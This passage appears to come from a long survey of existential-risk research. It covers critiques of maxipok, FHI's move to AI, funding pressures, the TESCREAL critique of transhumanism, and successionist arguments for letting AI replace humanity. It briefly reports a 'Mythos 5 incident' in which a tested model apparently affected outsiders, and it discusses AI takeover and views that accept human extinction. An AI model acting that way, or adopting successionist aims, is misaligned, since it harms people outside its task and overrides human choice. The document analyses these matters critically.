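If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the added safety raises its expected value by (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the loss of freedom lowers it by 1 × (100 − 95) = 5. Forming the government therefore lowers the expected value by 4 points, yet under maxipok people should form it. If the risk from terrorists were above 5%, forming it would be the better choice under both expected value and maxipok.

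Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. In that case, the only thing worth changing is the chance of a very good future. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three reasons to expect futures to divide this way.

The view that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best possible could be wrong if an immortal dictator took over. The dictator might find out what is good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

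Value may also have an upper limit that is easy to approach. A hundred billion free and happy people, on an Earth with a restored natural environment, already seems close to ideal. Few would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better still. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many people in torment is about ten times as bad. Futures in which humanity survives could then range from wonderful to far worse than extinction, and a rule that treats survival as the main goal might be badly wrong.

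*Beyond Existential Risk* considers the possibility that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than nearly all the other likely uses, so that a future that missed it would be almost worthless. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, which suggests that some experiences are vastly better than others. But perceived brightness rises only with the logarithm of the light's intensity, and pleasure may work in a similar way. The paper leaves the question open. Even if the best use is that much better, different groups might control different parts of space. If groups with good values held 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, which is neither very good nor worthless.

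These differences matter in the long run only if they last. The paper suggests that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can make exact copies of itself and check them against backups. A group that settled a star system might defend it for ever against much stronger attackers. According to the paper, values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. It therefore recommends working on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

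*Against Maxipok*, a shorter version on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew some good replies. One reader argued that a rule of thumb cannot be false, and that people should compare it with other rules. A single counterexample does not show that people who follow maxipok do worse than people who try to identify grand challenges. The reader also suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future with less than a tenth of its possible value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. In *Discussion Thread*, from an earlier debate among effective altruists, a contributor likewise called improving the futures in which humanity survives a way to reduce existential risk. This is true of preventing drastic losses, but not of preventing a 5% loss like the one in the world government example.

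Another reader argued that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should last for ever. A group that abandons maxipok to improve the long-term future may end up imposing its own idea of a good one.

The Forethought paper shows that maxipok cannot be the only rule, but not how often the rule goes wrong. The world government example depends on knowing that the government would reduce all future value by 5%, which is even harder to estimate than a 1% risk of extinction. Still, an institute that took the objection seriously would study digital beings and space law as well as disasters, and it would look more carefully at what people propose to give up for safety.

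### From human enhancement to AI

FHI's largest change of direction began before it published the three tests. From 2006 to 2008, its European project on human enhancement studied ways to improve thinking and memory. By 2010, after many papers and workshops, the staff had concluded that enhancement would probably have little effect over the next few years compared with AI or global catastrophes. Enhancement was not neglected either, since academics and the public were still very interested in it.

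FHI's staff had worried about AI for years, but it became a core part of their academic research only as Bostrom's chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The problem turned out to be much deeper than anyone there had expected. A study group discussed his drafts, and its members began writing papers of their own. The staff already considered AI important, so the main change was probably that they thought they could learn more about it.

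MacAskill attended the seminars on the book in 2012 and 2013. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had found them frustrating, but he now gives the influence of that early work as one reason for his current research. Another is that he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

Many AI researchers doubted that AI safety was a real science, so FHI's staff published at the conferences those researchers attended. The staff also came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to make sure developers used it. This led to Dafoe's governance programme of 2017.

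In this case FHI followed its tests fairly well, and AI's progress since then has made the choice look good. A new institute applying the same tests now would reach a different answer, because AI safety is much less neglected. It would have to look for the parts of the subject that others still neglect.

### Different priorities in 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge all fear that AI could end humanity, but they have chosen very different work. MIRI turned from technical research to campaigning for a halt because its leaders became less confident that the technical problems could be solved.

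FLI has broader concerns, but most of its public campaigning is about AI. It appears to think that AI policy most lacks public pressure.

The Cambridge centre studies biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. This breadth makes sense for anyone who distrusts rankings like the one in the table above, where changing one input can move a danger from first place to last. MIRI has much less reason to spread its research, because its budget is small and its leaders are confident about which danger will come first.

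### Money, people and university rules

Centres also study what funders will pay for. In its early years, FHI took on less relevant work to pay its bills. Its staff did the enhancement work they had promised the European Union, but tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more.

The insurer Amlin brought its own question to FHI, about the danger of insurers sharing the same catastrophe models. No ranking of existential risks would have put this near the top, but FHI produced a scoring system for the danger in 2015. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed it over to another group at Oxford.

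Other funders influenced FHI's work more subtly. The Oxford Martin School expected its researchers to say how their work could change the world, which encouraged FHI to deal with governments. The school's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012, though Sandberg counts another £1.2 million up to 2014 through a school programme on future technology. The European Research Council's grant paid for research on how to make decisions under deep uncertainty without relying on the precautionary principle. Only the later grants from Open Philanthropy gave FHI much freedom to choose its research topics. Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute that long-term money with few conditions is worth more than a large amount.

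Funders can shape a field by deciding what to ask for. In 2015 GiveWell listed the topics on which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited proposals. The computer science topics included proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is right, and keeping control of a system once it is running. FLI also invited work on law, jobs and autonomous weapons. A researcher with a promising idea outside these topics had less reason to apply.

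GiveWell considered whether AI deserved a donor's attention. Its reviewers started with two common reasons for choosing a cause, that the stakes were high and few philanthropists were involved. They then tried to find out why most computer scientists had ignored the arguments for concern about AI, but paused the investigation when they heard about a conference on the subject, which they attended. Afterwards, many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI safe and beneficial. The reviewers took this as some evidence that the concern was reasonable, although they were unsure how many signatories feared losing control of AI.

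MIRI and FHI had concentrated on AI that escapes human control and had done much less on governments using AI for war, surveillance or repression. Dario Amodei, who advised GiveWell and now runs Anthropic, suggested that AI's effect on military strategy might be one of the most understudied and serious risks, and one of the hardest to reduce. This risk would score high for scale and neglectedness but low for solvability. Multiplying these three scores is simple, but a field made up mostly of philosophers and computer scientists may not notice such a subject in the first place.

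A centre's choice of subjects also depends on its staff. When FHI had money, its researchers had a good deal of freedom to form their own groups, so new subjects often depended on who was there to lead them. Sandberg carried on with the ethics of brain enhancement after the institute had moved on. FHI already had a biosafety team when COVID-19 appeared, which helped it quickly start measuring how well lockdowns and other restrictions worked. Many applicants were too attached to narrow topics, so in 2018 FHI started a two-year programme to train young researchers to work across disciplines.

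Oxford's rules further limited what FHI could study. FHI belonged to the philosophy faculty, and Sandberg found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, a serious handicap for an institute that wanted to study engineered viruses. Later, the hiring freeze affected FHI's choice of research more than any ranking of risks did, because it could not replace researchers who left. By 2022 FHI could not update its website, so its last public statement of purpose dates from 2020.

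## Whether transhumanist aims distort research on risk

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did more than any other centre to set the field's priorities, and it had a transhumanist director. Critics argue that transhumanism shaped what researchers count as a disaster, which disasters they study and what they recommend.

The strongest version of the criticism is that a small, wealthy and mostly male group has mistaken its own hopes for the interests of humanity. Its members want superintelligence and posthumans, and they treat a failure to get them as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, so building the dangerous machine "safely" looks like the only responsible course. Critics add that the group's warnings bring it money and influence and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, and that some of its members would not mind if machines eventually replaced humans.

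This criticism combines the claims that transhumanists started the field, that its basic terms contain transhumanist values, and that its advice depends on those values. Somebody could accept the first two and still think the advice is sound.

### Where the field came from

The historical claim is largely right. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide research on existential risk into three waves and describe the first as explicitly transhumanist. People have written about natural causes of human extinction since the late nineteenth century, but the academic field is only about twenty years old.

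Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, trace the history further back. In a 2024 paper they grouped transhumanism with Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the movement around Yudkowsky's writings), effective altruism and longtermism, and named the bundle TESCREAL after the initials. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

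Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics, as Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters encouraged some people to have children and tried to prevent others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres find the same preoccupation with IQ in both. In the Tribune interview *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres called early transhumanism "eugenics on steroids".

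Gebru and Torres have some evidence for linking transhumanism to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom posted his 1996 email about race and intelligence to the Extropians' mailing list. Transhumanists answer that eugenicists wanted to control other people's reproduction, often by force, whereas they want people to choose for themselves. Gebru and Torres doubt that transhumanism broke so completely with eugenics.

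Even if they are right, an idea's origins are poor evidence about whether it is true. Galton also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers still use. Likewise, the danger of an engineered virus does not depend on who first warned about it.

James Hughes, the transhumanist who wanted inspectors in laboratories everywhere, regards the TESCREAL label as guilt by association. He and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied to it in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and they were still disputing the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). Hughes's own case illustrates the problem, because the label groups him with Max More, who opposed coercive measures like those inspections.

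Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and others care mainly about malaria or farm animals. Torres has replied that belonging to one of the seven movements does not make someone a TESCREAList. That answers the counterexamples, but it also means that critics have to show what a particular person believes and cannot infer it from membership of a movement.

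Gebru and Torres's list of influential believers includes both Marc Andreessen, who called slowing AI a form of murder, and Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the board of an institute that campaigns to ban superintelligence. Torres has written that accelerationists and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Even if they do, that vision cannot determine what they think should be done, since people who share it can reach opposite conclusions.

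An essay on a forum for effective altruists, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the argument from origins to the critics themselves, tracing their language about millenarianism to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Torres's personal history would be awkward on the same grounds, though none of this makes Torres wrong. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), Torres recalls being horrified by Kurzweil's predictions in about 2006, then accepting them as inevitable and working as a research assistant on Kurzweil's next book. Torres now rejects the predictions and is founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL.

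### Hopes presented as precautions

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" in *Effective Altruism* (2023). Gleiberman argues that transhumanists realized around 2000 that radical libertarianism and open enthusiasm for uploading and immortality put people off, so they presented the same programme as humanitarian work.

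Some transhumanists stressed the lives their project would save. In 2002, the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small donation would do more good anywhere else. Others stressed the dangers, which Gleiberman thinks worked better. Admitting a project's flaws in advance takes away the critics' best material, a tactic Gleiberman calls inoculation. An important piece of evidence is a 2002 strategy text in which Hughes advised transhumanists to leave behind their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and widely available.

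Hughes's text shows that transhumanists thought about their public image, but not that their fear of extinction was a tactic. The Extropians were already discussing nanotechnological disaster in 1997 on their own mailing list, where they were talking to one another rather than to donors. If the fear were a cover story, it should also have left the real plan intact, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now spends much of its money trying to stop people from building what Yudkowsky originally set out to build.

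Gleiberman's claim about what transhumanists would regard as failure is better supported. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable, on an astronomical scale, to AGI wiping people out. Anyone who believes this has a reason to prefer research on safe superintelligence to a permanent ban, whatever the evidence on safety, and governments that take advice from such people should know that.

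Gebru and Torres similarly argue that a company can warn about a future apocalypse to present itself as a guardian of humanity and avoid blame for the harm its products do now. They also think AGI is unsafe by design, because nobody can write a full set of tests for a system meant to do everything. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test as they would a bridge or a medical device.

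The Mythos 5 incident supports the critics on testing, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not realized that it needed to tell the model to leave outsiders alone. But the critics' remedy is close to the one that Drexler, a founder of the tradition they attack, proposed in 2019 while working at FHI. He recommended a collection of AI services that each do a limited job.

### A definition with an ideal built in

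The most careful version of the criticism came from Carla Cremer, who worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) describes a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, including the well-being of additional beings who could be created. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future can matter more than anything that happens to people now.

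Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and nobody can identify a threat to that potential without some idea of what it is. In *The Precipice*, Ord tried to leave the question open by suggesting that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people first have to know which futures to avoid before they can reduce the risk of them. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who values freedom or equality more than technology might disagree.

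The critics accept that some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, need no long reflection, because almost nobody wants them. They also give Bostrom credit for stating his values openly, which lets readers reject them. But when a researcher uses a neutral word like "potential", even the researcher may not notice the value it implies. The vagueness also has practical effects. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

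Torres (2026) takes the argument about definitions much further in *AI Safety, Explained*, reasoning that if an existential catastrophe is anything that prevents a posthuman utopia, then an "aligned" superintelligence is one that delivers the utopia. This leaves out half of Bostrom's definition, which also covers plain extinction. It also doesn't match how people now use the word "alignment". AISI, for example, classed the Mythos 5 incident partly as a failure of alignment without referring to posthumans. Torres does restrict the claim to AI safety as its founders conceived it.

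Cremer and Kemp also object to how few kinds of people do the research and pay for it. Most of the centres are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. By December 2021 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6% were consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. (That describes transhumanists, though, and most people who study existential risk today never joined the association.)

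In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk. A defender can answer that every small field attracts people with unusual priorities, and that it is a reasonable division of labour for longtermists to work on extinction while others work on poverty or justice. This is a good answer if longtermists only do research, but a weaker one once they advise governments on risks that everyone has to bear.

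Dependence on a few funders could also discourage criticism. In a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the paper's two authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. People had disagreed about whether they should publish it and whether funders would punish them and their institutions. This fear does not prove that any funder would have done so, but it may lead young researchers who share it to choose other topics.

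### Taking the values out

One way to find out which conclusions depend on transhumanist values is to ask which ones a person without those values could still accept. The table lists the beliefs still open to someone who sees nothing better in posthumans and would be content for people to live much as they do now for another million years.

| Conclusion | Without transhumanist values |
|---|---|
| Human extinction would be a disaster | Unchanged |
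| A superintelligence with the wrong goal could kill everyone | Unchanged, because it is a claim about machines |
| Governments should spend more to prevent global catastrophes | Unchanged, because the benefit to people alive now is enough |
| Preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else | Depends on counting future people, who could be ordinary humans |
| People should build superintelligence eventually | Weaker, though it might still cure diseases |
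| Never becoming posthuman would be an existential disaster | Gone |

Many people who hold no transhumanist views accept the first three. Bill Joy feared extinction and wanted to stop the research. Cremer and Kemp reject the field's main framework but call the study of global catastrophes vital. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause and gives no weight to the billions who would never be born.

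Critics most often wrongly blame transhumanism when they discuss the fourth conclusion. Bostrom could make his case with ordinary people who never leave the Earth, so the priority he gives to extinction comes from adding up future lives. In The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that the field treats genocide as less important than extinction, but that ranking also comes from adding up future lives. Bostrom did call the great disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", but someone who had never heard of uploading could say the same if they cared enough about the next billion years.

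Bostrom's most alarming proposal doesn't depend on transhumanism either. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," he argued that if technology ever lets almost anyone destroy civilization, preventing this might take extremely intrusive surveillance and policing of everybody. Cremer and Kemp answer that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They reject the defense that it was only a thought experiment, because Bostrom promoted it in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. But anyone who ranks survival far above freedom could agree with him, including people who want humans to stay as they are.

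Researchers who reject transhumanism's values may still accept its forecasts, and those forecasts may be where transhumanism has misled people most. Transhumanists expected certain technologies to work partly because they had thought about them for years, and perhaps partly because they wanted them. In 2002 Bostrom ranked nanotechnology as the greatest danger, but nobody has built a molecular assembler since.

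Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, attacks the forecast for AI on similar grounds in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He argues that talk of superintelligence owes a great deal to science fiction and religious longing, and complains that Bostrom treats superintelligence as "obviously plausible" without explaining how it would come about. The same complaint was reasonable about nanofactories, but it is much weaker about AI, given recent progress.

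Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require that, because power is useful for many other goals. Grba has a better point about whose values a machine should follow, since developers often write as if human interests didn't conflict.

Values could also affect which remedies researchers prefer. Cremer and Kemp noticed that people who study existential risk readily support bans on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Ord considered AI the largest risk, but in *The Precipice* he recommended research on making AGI safe and did not recommend delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect the reason for this difference is that AGI is central to the future transhumanists hope for, whereas dangerous viruses are not.

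This is probably the best evidence that transhumanist hopes have distorted advice. Another possible explanation is that AI has far more customers and is harder to ban, though Cremer and Kemp had yet to see a convincing argument for it. The pattern has weakened since they wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban even though they still hope for a superintelligence that turns out well. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses them of dishonesty because their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out that hope. But transhumanists and their opponents can support the same ban for decades before they disagree about lifting it.

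### Digital successors

The values matter much more when the question is who should survive. Bostrom's definition covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which does not have to be human. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), FHI sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life of any kind, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. If humans died out and happy machines took over the galaxy, this might not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

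In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks calls the belief that AI should replace humans "successionism" and describes two kinds of people who hold it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that itself warns about extinction.

Accelerationists think greater intelligence is the natural next stage of life. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Utilitarians might also accept succession, out of kindness, if machines could be much happier and far more numerous than people.

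Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has estimated that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction for the first reason and about 10% because AI would be morally better. These figures are his impressions rather than survey results, but the view does exist within the industry. David Krueger, another AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in AI want it to replace humanity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

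In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Bostrom discussed the utilitarian case by imagining "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. They considered a compromise in which these minds receive 99.99% of everything and humans keep 0.01%. A total utilitarian loses almost nothing by agreeing. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of the stars in Bostrom's supercluster would be a billion.

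The compromise works only if somebody can guarantee it. Hendrycks asks what a utilitarian would do when forced to choose. To use invented numbers, suppose a future that humans keep for themselves is worth 1, a future full of blissful machines is worth 10,000, and releasing the machines means that all humans die. A utilitarian who simply adds up well-being should release the machines if there is more than a one in 10,000 chance that their lives will go well. Hendrycks imagines voters deciding to keep people in charge, and utilitarian employees at an AI company deciding that they know better than the voters.

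Effective altruists have objected that this gives nobody a reason to hurry. A superintelligence with arbitrary goals would fill the universe with neither happy machines nor happy people, so even a successionist needs to solve the alignment problem first. They also point out that their movement worries about human extinction almost obsessively. A utilitarian may also doubt that machines can feel anything, and if they can't, replacing people with them would be a total loss.

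Hendrycks's evidence about particular people is weak. It includes friendships, marriages and a shared house among effective altruists and Anthropic staff. This is the same guilt by association that Hughes complains of, and Hendrycks admits that possibly none of these people would endorse extinction. Two quotations from people linked to Forethought, the Oxford non-profit, are more relevant. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

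Hendrycks wants the US government to eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, which would mean officials judging employees by their moral philosophy. Hendrycks's alternative to utilitarianism is "Eigenism", in which people weight one another's well-being by how closely they are connected. Critics reply that this weighting could excuse favouring one's own sex or race.

Torres agrees with Hendrycks about the danger and calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist". The phrase covers futures as different as a machine killing everybody and people choosing over many generations to alter themselves until no *Homo sapiens* remain, without anyone dying because of it. Transhumanists have spent decades warning about the first and hope for something like the second. Opponents of transhumanism may think both would be a loss, but few would think them equally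 bad.

Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what could kill people from arguments about which future is best, and let the public deliberate about the risks that precautions would impose. They accept that the two subjects will overlap, since nobody can decide what a precaution is worth without some view of the future it protects. Researchers could still publish separate estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone and the chance that humanity never becomes posthuman, and say which their advice is meant to reduce.
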